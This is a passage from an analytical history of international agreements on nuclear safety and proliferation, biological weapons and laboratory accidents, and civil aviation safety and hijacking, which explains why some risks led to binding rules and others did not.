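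There are three other explanations for why the United States shared with some countries and not others:

- **Proliferation risk:** A lock is part of a weapon's arming system, so explaining it could reveal something about the weapon's design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the United States to help any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons. This may explain the refusal to help Pakistan, but China is one of the five.
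- **Riskier postures:** RAND reports that American officials feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control of them. A safety device can therefore increase the total danger, as in the models where reducing the risk of disaster leads rivals to race. But the same objection could have applied to the Soviet Union.
- **Political cost:** Helping China was unpopular after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and helping Pakistan could have looked like a reward for its 1998 tests. Kennedy, however, shared the idea of locks only two months after the Cuban crisis.

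Political difficulty is hard to separate from technical complexity. A speech about a simple lock is easy both politically and technically, whereas years of work between weapons laboratories give opponents something to attack. Four cases are too few to decide between the explanations, but they show that a high risk of misuse is not enough to bring about cooperation. Many American officials worried more about the security of Pakistan's weapons than of China's, and neither country got the locks.

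### Reactor accidents and safety conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Two conventions opened for signature on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn others if radioactive material from an accident may cross a border and endanger them. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. A second convention, on assistance, allows a state to request help after an accident, but other states can decline. The IAEA had already written guidelines on both subjects, which helped the negotiators work quickly.

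The conventions also came quickly partly because the fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor but released little radioactivity, and it led to no convention. One accident does little to change an estimate of how often reactors fail, but Chernobyl showed governments that a failure in one country could harm many others and that the country responsible might keep it secret.

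The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 was meant to make reactors safer, which neither of the earlier two conventions had done. It relies on peer review. Governments report on the safety of their civil nuclear power plants, read each other's reports and question each other at meetings about every three years. The convention does not provide for penalties or compulsory inspections. A government should close a plant that it cannot make safe, but it may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when setting the date.

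After a second major accident, at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on preventing long-term contamination, which would also have applied to upgrades of existing plants. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls

Misuse of civil technology led to much stricter rules. A reactor fuelled with uranium also makes plutonium, which a state can separate and use in bombs. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The forecast may have been too high, or the treaty it encouraged may have worked.

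Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that renounce nuclear weapons in return for help with civil technology must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty does not require them to accept safeguards.

Motives other than fear of misuse also shaped the treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes it as one of several superpower responses to shared problems. He quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who argued at the time that these agreements reduced the chances of nuclear war in a way that preserved the existing distribution of power. For example, keeping the bomb from West Germany suited Moscow for reasons that had little to do with accidents or terrorists.

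India, which had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. It had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. A device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, so only the stated purpose distinguished a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. That year Fred Iklé, head of the US arms control agency, described peaceful explosions and a nuclear test ban as "closely interrelated" issues in a memo summarised in the U.S. State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*.

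The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common rules in 1978. Buyers of sensitive items had to accept safeguards, protect the material from theft and promise not to use the items for any nuclear explosion. In 1992 the group began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, with exceptions for the recognised nuclear powers. American law also requires countries buying American nuclear technology to get Washington's consent before they enrich, reprocess or pass on the material it covers, as New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains.

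Strategic interests can still override these rules. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear activities, after pressure from the United States, which wanted closer relations with India. Commercial interests also matter. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argues that neither China nor Russia wants a customer to have an accident or build a bomb, but doubts that either gives enough priority to safety and security when exporting reactors.

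### Why misuse led to stricter rules

The most important difference between reactor accidents and the spread of nuclear weapons is the government's intent. No government wants its reactor to explode, so others can mostly rely on it to try to prevent an accident, even if it lacks the skill or money. A government secretly building a bomb intends to deceive others, so they cannot rely on its promises and reports alone.

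This also explains why the 1971 agreement is mild even though it covers unauthorised use. Strict rules are most useful when the government itself is suspected of misuse, but neither superpower wanted its own officers to fire missiles without orders.

Accidents also hurt the country that causes them. The Soviet Union had to evacuate more than 100 000 people from around Chernobyl in 1986, so it had a strong reason to improve its reactors even without a treaty. A secret bomb programme, by contrast, gives its owner a military advantage and puts most of the danger on others.

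Bargaining power probably mattered too. The states that led the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations already had nuclear weapons, so compulsory inspections would apply to others. The suppliers could refuse to sell to any country that rejected their terms. Strict reactor safety rules would have burdened the countries with the most reactors, which had the most influence over the text.

A frightening accident can produce an agreement quickly if the agreement requires little of states, but the stricter nuclear rules took longer. The Chernobyl conventions took five months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came nearly seven years after the United Nations called for such an agreement in 1961, and the suppliers published their rules more than three years after India's test.

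### Caps on arsenals

Fear of accidents played a much smaller part in the caps on American and Soviet weapons. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was close to matching the American missile force and wanted recognition as an equal. The United States was paying for the Vietnam War and wanted to avoid an expensive arms race. According to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press), the freeze on offensive weapons they agreed to in 1972 was to last only five years, while the treaty on missile defences had no end date.

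When Kissinger and Dobrynin spoke in July 1970, accidental war was a less contentious subject than limits on weapons. Dobrynin promised no undue haggling over accidental war. Kissinger insisted on limiting offensive missiles and missile defences together, because he feared that the growing Soviet missile force could destroy American missiles in a first strike. Dobrynin doubted that they could agree on those terms. They also discussed whether to count American aircraft based near the Soviet Union. These disputes were about military advantage, and a shared fear of accidents did not settle them.

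Fear of accidents could even be an argument for building more weapons. One purpose of Safeguard, the missile defence system Nixon and Kissinger proposed in 1969, was to stop an accidental or small launch from the Soviet Union or China, according to the National Security Archive. The 1972 treaty sharply restricted such systems. The American and Soviet governments gave priority to limiting an arms race between defences and the missiles meant to overwhelm them. If accidents had been their main concern, they might have wanted better defences against a single stray missile.

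*The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that the Nixon administration sought stability, disarmament and military advantage when it negotiated that treaty. Stability means reducing each side's reasons to strike first, which also makes a false alarm less dangerous. The risk of failure therefore influenced the caps somewhat, mostly because a failure could turn a crisis into a war.

START I, signed in 1991, was the first agreement to make major cuts in both long-range delivery systems and warheads. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) notes that scholars still generally see it as a significant advance for arms control. The Chernobyl accident may have contributed to those cuts. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later wrote that it had made the effects of a nuclear explosion much easier for him to imagine. But he had already proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000 three months before the accident,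 in January 1986, so Chernobyl cannot have been where his policy began. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 could not have influenced the Western public during the negotiations, because the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s.

### After New START

Military competition also explains much of the failure to replace New START, which expired in February 2026. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits while the United States and Russia negotiated a successor. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) reports that President Trump did not respond. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, Washington did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own, and would consider new agreements only if China took part.

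China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) puts it at about 620 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. An equal cap at New START's level of 1,550 deployed warheads would allow China to more than double its entire stockpile. If all three cut their stockpiles by half, China would have about 310 warheads and the others more than 2,500 each. Beijing has proposed that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which would not require it to accept an equal cap or proportional cuts.

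Other disputes add to the distrust. American officials accuse China of conducting a prohibited nuclear test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response. The United States is also developing new missile interceptors, and the Arms Control Association expects them to make cuts in offensive weapons harder.

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026, held during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, did not resolve these disputes. The three leaders declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that they did not settle the dialogue's format. According to Reuters, Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

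The promise of dialogue adds little to what already existed. In January 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, said that each intended to strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, according to the text in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*. This statement resembles Article 1 of the 1971 agreement, which also leaves each government to judge its own precautions. The five have also held regular nuclear talks since 2010, and American officials say they have used them for quiet mid-level discussions of China's nuclear forces and testing. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the talks have produced no tangible results on arms control. As of December 2026, the United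 States was not negotiating limits with either Russia or China.

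## Biological weapons and laboratory accidents

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids states to make or keep germs and toxins for war, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapon. It provided for no inspections, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty had introduced compulsory safeguards on nuclear material four years earlier. Britain, which proposed the ban, admitted from the start that compliance would be impossible to verify.

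### The British proposal

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germs in war but not their production. Many of its parties, including Britain, reserved the right to use them against states that had not joined or that broke the rules. In August 1968 Britain proposed a convention that would ban production as well. SIPRI's *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1971), a history from a Stockholm peace research institute, reproduces the working paper, in which Britain conceded that verification in the usual sense was impossible because doctors and vets need the same organisms. The British representative added that any inspection system would be too intrusive for states to accept and still not fully effective. Britain saw the alternative to an unverified ban as doing nothing while the fear of germ warfare grew.

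Britain looked for alternatives to inspection. The 1968 paper suggested that UN experts investigate accusations. Under the draft treaty of July 1969, a state that believed it was under germ attack could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. The final text came from a Soviet redraft of March 1971, according to a written answer to the UK Parliament (1971). An MP was already asking the government to restore the Secretary-General's investigations. Under the convention as adopted, complaints go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any inquiry into its own conduct.

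### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention and without asking for anything in return. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reproduces many of the secret papers behind the decision. One lists three arguments against keeping lethal germs: nobody could be sure how large an area they would affect, the United States did not need them to deter a germ attack, and keeping them would limit its options in arms control.

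At a National Security Council meeting on 18 November, the president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, raised the problem of delay, since a disease might take two weeks to appear and retaliation might take another two. He also said nobody knew how such a disease would spread or whether it would start an epidemic. An army may harm its own soldiers and allies if it cannot predict where the wind will carry its germs or whom the first victims will infect.

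Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the germ weapons. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, pointed out that the agents and delivery systems cost just $7 million a year, and that reopening a closed factory would take two to three years. But he said the chiefs felt less strongly about germ weapons than about gas. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, saw no deterrent value in germ weapons. The United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, which were faster and more predictable.

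American intelligence knew very little about Soviet germ weapons, as the CIA director, Richard Helms, planned to tell the meeting. Such ignorance often makes governments unwilling to disarm, but it mattered less here because most American officials saw no need to match whatever the Soviet Union had. SIPRI records that an American negotiator later went further, arguing that inspection was unnecessary because states could give up their germ weapons even if another state openly kept its own.

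The decision was also fairly easy to reverse. Kissinger's notes for a meeting that October, published by the State Department as *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, say that the United States could quickly return to production if it continued its research and kept the existing factory ready. They also call the weapons' effectiveness and controllability "admittedly questionable".

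In the example of two rivals with a dangerous weapon, a state gives up the weapon unilaterally if it bears enough of the damage when the weapon fails. A germ weapon that can spread back to its owner comes close to that case. But a weapon that is likely to fail this way is also of little use in war, so its failure rate and its military value are hard to separate.

### Why germs and not gas

Britain said in its 1968 paper that verification was impossible for both gas and germs. The United States nevertheless insisted on verification before it would give up gas, and the treaty banning chemical weapons, which has inspectors, did not open for signature until 1993. According to SIPRI, the American reasoning was that gas works immediately and is predictable enough to use on a battlefield, so a state that secretly kept it could gain a serious advantage over one that complied. Britain and the United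 States later argued that a ban on germs would be easier to verify, but this is hard to reconcile with the British paper. The comparison between the two kinds of weapon suggests that difficult inspection blocks an agreement mainly when cheating would bring a large military gain.

Laird had another reason to treat the two weapons separately. In March 1968, about 6,000 sheep had died near the Army's Dugway test site in Utah after a nerve gas test, one of several scandals that made both programmes unpopular. Laird complained to the National Security Council that opponents of germ warfare also attacked chemical weapons, which he thought the country needed as a deterrent. Nixon's decision, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, abolished the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" and kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation. An accident with nerve gas may therefore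 have contributed to the United States' renunciation of biological weapons.

Communist and many non-aligned countries objected to treating biological weapons separately from chemical ones because they feared that a ban on germ weapons alone, which they considered of little military use, would make gas seem legitimate. Lord Shepherd, a British minister, told the UK Parliament in July 1969 that separate treatment offered a better chance of progress, and that the consequences of germ warfare perhaps made it the more urgent problem. Both sides had a point, since the biological weapons convention came quickly but the ban on gas took another two decades.

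Moral revulsion also helped. Britain argued that people abhorred germs even more than gas, and Laird told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes growing public criticism during the Vietnam War and DuBridge's hope that publicizing the decision would reduce public cynicism. But revulsion probably influenced the timing of the decision more than the choice of weapon, because it had not stopped the United States from developing germ weapons for more than 25 years, and people found gas repugnant too.

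Fear that poorer states would copy the weapons is harder to find in the official records. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a critic of the programme, sent his former colleague Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risks and limited usefulness. Meselson and others also warned that American research could show smaller countries how to threaten cities cheaply. A nuclear power has an interest in preventing that, but the secret options paper did not include proliferation among its three arguments against lethal germs. Britain's 1968 proposal would have required the ten or twelve states most advanced in microbiological research to ratify the convention before it took effect, which suggests that Britain was at least as worried about capable states as about poor ones.

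### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme. It soon set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose work on vaccines and medicines provided cover for weapons research. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments began to understand its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

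Soviet leaders may have doubted that the United States had stopped, and without inspections neither government could easily prove that it had no weapons programme. Wampler notes that a retired American general had claimed in 1964 that germ weapons could halt a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The United States also continued secret defensive research, and a Senate committee revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins despite Nixon's order. This came too late to explain why the Soviet programme expanded, but may have helped to keep it going.

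The American negotiator was right that Soviet cheating would not upset the nuclear balance. But the Soviet Union kept its germ weapons, even though it also had nuclear weapons and its germs were just as dependent on the wind and just as slow to act. So these drawbacks were not enough to make every nuclear power give up germ weapons.

### The Sverdlovsk accident

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped into the air from a military microbiology plant in Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The story was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and animals near the city had died of it. The security police took away the hospital records.

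The United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference. Moscow kept to its account and in 1988 sent doctors to the United States to present it. Some Western scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible.

In May 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, contradicted the official story by telling a newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city the following month. They interviewed survivors and victims' families, and mapped where people had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, published in 1994, reported the results.

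Investigators identified 77 people who had fallen ill, 66 of whom had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the plant to the city's southern edge, and farm animals had died in villages further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on a day shortly before the first people fell ill, whereas bad meat would have made people ill wherever they ate it. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

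The map showed where the spores came from, but it could not show that the plant was making weapons, because the convention allows work on vaccines and other protection, and a defensive laboratory can also have a leak. Proof of a weapons programme came from Yeltsin's admissions and from defectors. The accident still exposed the violation, because it drew attention to a secret military plant and led the government to tell a lie that the evidence could disprove.

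Sverdlovsk therefore counts against the general claim that accidents help cheats hide. An accident reveals more when an agreement leaves fewer innocent explanations for it. The later leak in Lanzhou infected far more people, but it came from a plant that openly made animal vaccine, so it was not evidence of a weapons programme. An accident is also useful as evidence only if outsiders can investigate it, which they could not do at Sverdlovsk for 13 years.

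Yeltsin banned offensive work in April 1992. The United States has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Dando and Whitby (2024) note that the convention's parties set up a working group in 2022 that may discuss verification and legally binding measures.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The convention's drafters were mainly concerned with governments, but later attacks came from a cult and, probably, a lone scientist. The cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had money, trained scientists and a willingness to kill, but its germ attacks failed. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. Its deadly mass attacks, including the one on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, used nerve gas.

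The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Wampler, writing during the investigation, reported that the powder closely resembled what the US military had made before 1969. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges. A 2011 National Research Council review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

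If the FBI was right, the material came from research that the convention permits. The United States responded to the attacks by tightening laboratory controls, but it also spent much more on defensive research. That spending was meant to reduce the harm from an attack, but it gave more people access to dangerous germs and so may also have created more opportunities for misuse.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It binds every UN member, including those that have not joined the Biological Weapons Convention. States must not help non-state groups obtain these weapons, and must make it a crime for such groups to acquire or use them. They must also account for and guard dangerous materials, and control borders and exports. A committee collects reports from governments but has no inspectors. In 2022 the Council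 extended the committee's mandate to November 2032.

Governments generally have less to fear from these duties than from inspections, because none of them wants a terrorist group to acquire anthrax. The United States had rejected the convention's proposed verification protocol in July 2001 because, according to Wampler, it doubted that the measures would work and feared they would put its defensive research and companies' secrets at risk. The anthrax letters did not change its position. The Security Council's 15 members imposed Resolution 1540 on all other states, so it is not purely an agreement, and some governments objected to the Council making law this way.

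Fear of terrorists led governments to accept duties to police their own citizens, but unlike nuclear safeguards, these duties do little to stop a government itself from cheating.

### Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves before their governments acted. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, and researchers largely complied.

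In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that some experiments should still wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Institutions that break them can lose their funding, so a voluntary pause led to enforceable rules. Officials relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated, and a revised version still applies.

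The conditions for restraint were unusually favourable. The field was small, its members depended on a few funders, and the pause only delayed their work. They also saw the danger as accidents, which no researcher wanted. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up institutes to apply the new genetics to weapons, and appeals to colleagues' caution were unlikely to stop that work.

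The convention does apply to the new techniques. In a March 1977 letter to Meselson, the British Embassy in Washington (1977) confirmed the British government's view that the ban covers agents made with recombinant DNA if they have no peaceful justification. The convention governs the purpose of an experiment, while the Asilomar precautions dealt with how scientists should do it.

### Moratoria on research that makes pathogens more dangerous

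A harder dispute concerns experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that make a pathogen more infectious or deadly. Supporters say these experiments can help scientists recognise a coming pandemic and prepare for it. Critics reply that the benefits are small and that a single escape could start a pandemic.

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. Leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012, extended it to a year, and then resumed the work in countries that had settled their safety rules. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, partly because of accidents at federal laboratories that year. In December 2017 it replaced this pause with a special review.

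The unresolved question of whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident made the subject more political. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China. He also suspended funding for such research elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy, but they missed the 120-day deadline.

Governments control this research mostly through funding. An American funding rule does not bind foreign governments and has little effect on privately funded laboratories. Strict rules in one country could also push the work to countries with weaker rules.

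No treaty limits such research, although the view that shared risk helps agreement would lead us to expect one, since a pandemic would harm every country. This may be partly because governments have only incomplete accident records and so cannot agree on how likely an escape is. They also disagree about the value of the research and which experiments a limit should cover.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Standing |
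|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | States that have joined | In force, without inspections |
| NIH guidelines after Asilomar, 1976 | Institutions with NIH funding for such research | In force, as revised |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | All UN members | In force; committee's mandate runs to 2032 |
| Flu researchers' pause, 2012 | Nobody legally; researchers joined voluntarily | Ended in 2013 |
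| US funding pause, 2014 | Researchers with federal funding | Ended in 2017 |
| US executive order, 2025 | US agencies and researchers with federal funding | Suspension lasts until a new policy replaces it |
| Call not to create mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody legally; scientists and funders may adopt it | Voluntary |

Only the convention and Resolution 1540 bind states under international law, and neither sets safety limits for peaceful research.

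### Mirror bacteria

The most recent call for restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things could take either of two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth consistently uses one form for its proteins and the other for its DNA, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. In December 2024 Adamala and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural enemies might be unable to control it. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world.

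They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support such work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought the technology was at least ten years away. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror cells.

Restraint should be easier with mirror bacteria than with existing weapons, because no government has any to give up and no industry depends on them. A state that released them would also endanger its own people, as it would with a contagious germ weapon. But nobody has made mirror bacteria, so their failure rate can't be measured, and the case for restraint rests on predictions about how they would behave. Scientists also disagree about how early to stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs, and the 2024 warning did not oppose research on them, but some of that research could bring scientists closer to making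 a mirror bacterium.

The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already forbids states from making mirror bacteria as weapons. But a laboratory that made them for peaceful research and then let them escape might cause the same disaster without violating the convention.

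## Civil and military aviation

Civil aviation, unlike peaceful biological research, has binding international safety standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which nearly every state has joined. Attempts to restrict aerial bombing began earlier, in 1899, and mostly failed.

### Common rules for civil flight

Under the Chicago Convention, each state controls the airspace above its territory, so foreign airlines need that state's permission to run scheduled flights there. ICAO publishes standards on matters such as pilots' licences, air traffic control and maintenance as annexes to the convention. A government that departs from a standard has to notify ICAO. Other governments use ICAO's audits to help decide whether a country's pilots' licences and aircraft certificates meet the minimum standards. If they don't, those governments can refuse to recognise them, and the country's airlines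 can lose their routes abroad.

Some of the rules are easy to keep because they solve a coordination problem. Pilots and controllers need shared radio procedures and rules for keeping aircraft apart, and a state that invented its own would endanger its own planes. Other rules cost money, and an airline might be tempted to skimp on them. But a crash is hard to hide, destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens customers away. International flights also carry foreigners, whose governments will demand an explanation for a crash. As with reactors, those responsible therefore have good reason to take care even without a treaty.

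Annex 13, which ICAO adopted in 1951, sets out how the country where an accident happens should investigate it. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. Investigators should circulate a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Many countries fly the same models, so finding a fault in one country can save lives in another.

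Even these rules took decades to cover the main Cold War rivals. The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined the convention only in 1970, two years after its airline Aeroflot began flying to New York. The People's Republic of China began participating in ICAO in 1974.

### Agreements on hijackers

In the early Cold War, Western governments gave asylum to people who hijacked aircraft to escape from communist countries. In 1961 Cuba proposed that it and the United States return each other's hijackers, but the Kennedy administration refused. Most of the hijackings between the two countries had brought refugees to Florida, so Cuba bore most of the harm.

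The direction of hijackings then reversed. Hijackers worldwide tried to seize more than 300 flights between 1968 and 1972, and many of them took American airliners to Cuba. The United States now wanted a treaty that denied hijackers asylum. Britain, Denmark and several Latin American countries resisted, but opposition weakened after Palestinian militants hijacked several airliners in September 1970 and blew them up. Governments signed the Hague Convention three months later. The Montreal Convention followed in 1971, after bombs had exploded on two European airliners in a single day.

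| Agreement | What it covers | What a state must do with a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Convention, 1963 | Crimes on board aircraft | No duty to extradite or prosecute; the state helps passengers and crew continue their journey |
| Hague Convention, 1970 | Hijacking | Extradite, or refer the case to its prosecutors |
| Montreal Convention, 1971 | Sabotage and bombing | Extradite, or refer the case to its prosecutors |
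| US-Cuba memorandum, 1973 | Hijacking of aircraft and ships between the two countries | Return for trial, or try for the offence with the most severe penalty |

Cuba refused to join the Hague Convention because it wanted to make an agreement with the United States as an equal. The two countries had no diplomatic relations, so they negotiated through the Swiss embassy. In a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger advised Nixon to send Cuba a draft, and Nixon agreed. The talks stalled because Washington still expected to give asylum to most hijackers who came from Cuba.

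In November 1972, three fugitives seized a Southern Airways jet, demanded $10 million and threatened to crash it into a nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They shot the co-pilot and eventually landed in Havana. Cuba did not want to become a refuge for violent criminals and feared a major air disaster. The United States and Cuba now both stood to lose from further hijackings, and they reached an agreement about three months later.

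Under the agreement between the United States and Cuba, published in the United Nations' *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (1974), either country could treat a hijacker leniently only if the person was wanted for strictly political reasons, was in imminent danger of death and had no other way to leave. The hijacker also must not have hurt anyone or extorted money. Each country promised to punish people who used its territory to prepare attacks on aircraft or ships travelling to or from the other. Cuba had long complained of such attacks by exiles in the United States.

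The agreement lasted four years. In October 1976 opponents of the Cuban government bombed a Cuban airliner off Barbados, killing all 73 people aboard. Castro blamed the CIA and gave notice that Cuba would end the agreement. *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana* calls the decision unjustified and arbitrary. The episode supports the argument that misuse can end an agreement when governments cannot tell a private crime from a violation by the other side.

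Cuba nevertheless went on punishing hijackers. The Southern Airways hijackers spent years in Cuban prisons and then faced American courts. In the summer of 1980, Cubans who had recently arrived in the United States hijacked a series of airliners to return to Cuba, some using bottles of petrol. The wave ended after Cuba sent two hijackers back to the United States for trial that September. American courts later also showed less sympathy for hijackers from Cuba, and convicted several who had taken two airliners to Florida in 2003.

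### Treaties or airport screening

Hijackings of American airliners almost stopped in 1973. American airports began screening all passengers on 5 January, and the agreement with Cuba took effect six weeks later, so either measure could have been responsible. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, used data up to 1972 to forecast how many hijackings would have followed without screening if the chance of catching a hijacker had stayed the same. The forecast was several times the actual number. But the data also predated the agreement with Cuba, so the forecast cannot separate the effects of the two measures.

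Dugan, Lafree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that hijacking attempts became less common after airports introduced metal detectors and police at checkpoints, and that fewer hijackers headed for Cuba after it made hijacking a crime. These measures had no clear effect on hijackings by terrorists.

Screening probably did more than international agreements to end the wave of hijackings of American aircraft. Ransom hijackings also declined, including those in which the hijacker planned to escape by parachute rather than go to Cuba. Hijackings of other countries' aircraft fell much less in 1973, although the Hague Convention was already in force. The American wave did not return when the agreement with Cuba lapsed in 1977. But the events of 1980 suggest that screening alone was not enough to stop people who wanted to reach Cuba and thought they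 could stay there.

The conventions were weaker still when a government was under suspicion. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Britain and the United States accused two Libyan agents, but Libya refused to hand them over, arguing that the Montreal Convention allowed it to prosecute them itself. In 1992 the UN Security Council banned flights to and from Libya and imposed other sanctions. Libya surrendered the two men in 1999. The flight ban thus helped to enforce a rule that the convention had left Libya to enforce itself.

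### Airliners shot down

On 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007 strayed far off course from Alaska to Seoul and crossed Soviet territory. A Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet government claimed the plane had been spying. It secretly recovered the flight recorders, which Russia handed over only after the Soviet Union collapsed. ICAO investigators concluded in 1993 that the crew had not noticed that the autopilot was failing to follow the planned route, and that Soviet officers had assumed the plane was an American reconnaissance aircraft.

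In May 1984 ICAO's members unanimously adopted Article 3 bis, an amendment to the Chicago Convention which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Adoption took eight months, but the amendment did not take effect until 1998, when enough states had ratified it.

A ban on attacking airliners does little to prevent mistakes, because an officer who mistakes an airliner for a military aircraft does not think the ban applies. The crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made this mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Iranian forces made a similar mistake in January 2020, when they shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 and killed 176. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union took a more practical step in 1985 by agreeing to link their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific, much as the hotline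 linked Washington and Moscow.

The first ruling on Article 3 bis concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Ukraine handed the accident investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. In a separate criminal investigation, investigators concluded that the missile launcher came from a Russian army unit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*. Russia denies involvement.

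In May 2025 ICAO's Council of 36 member states found that Russia had breached the article. ICAO described this as the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. In June the Council ordered Russia to begin negotiating reparations with the Netherlands and Australia. Russia instead appealed to the International Court of Justice in September. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia challenges the evidence and argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict.

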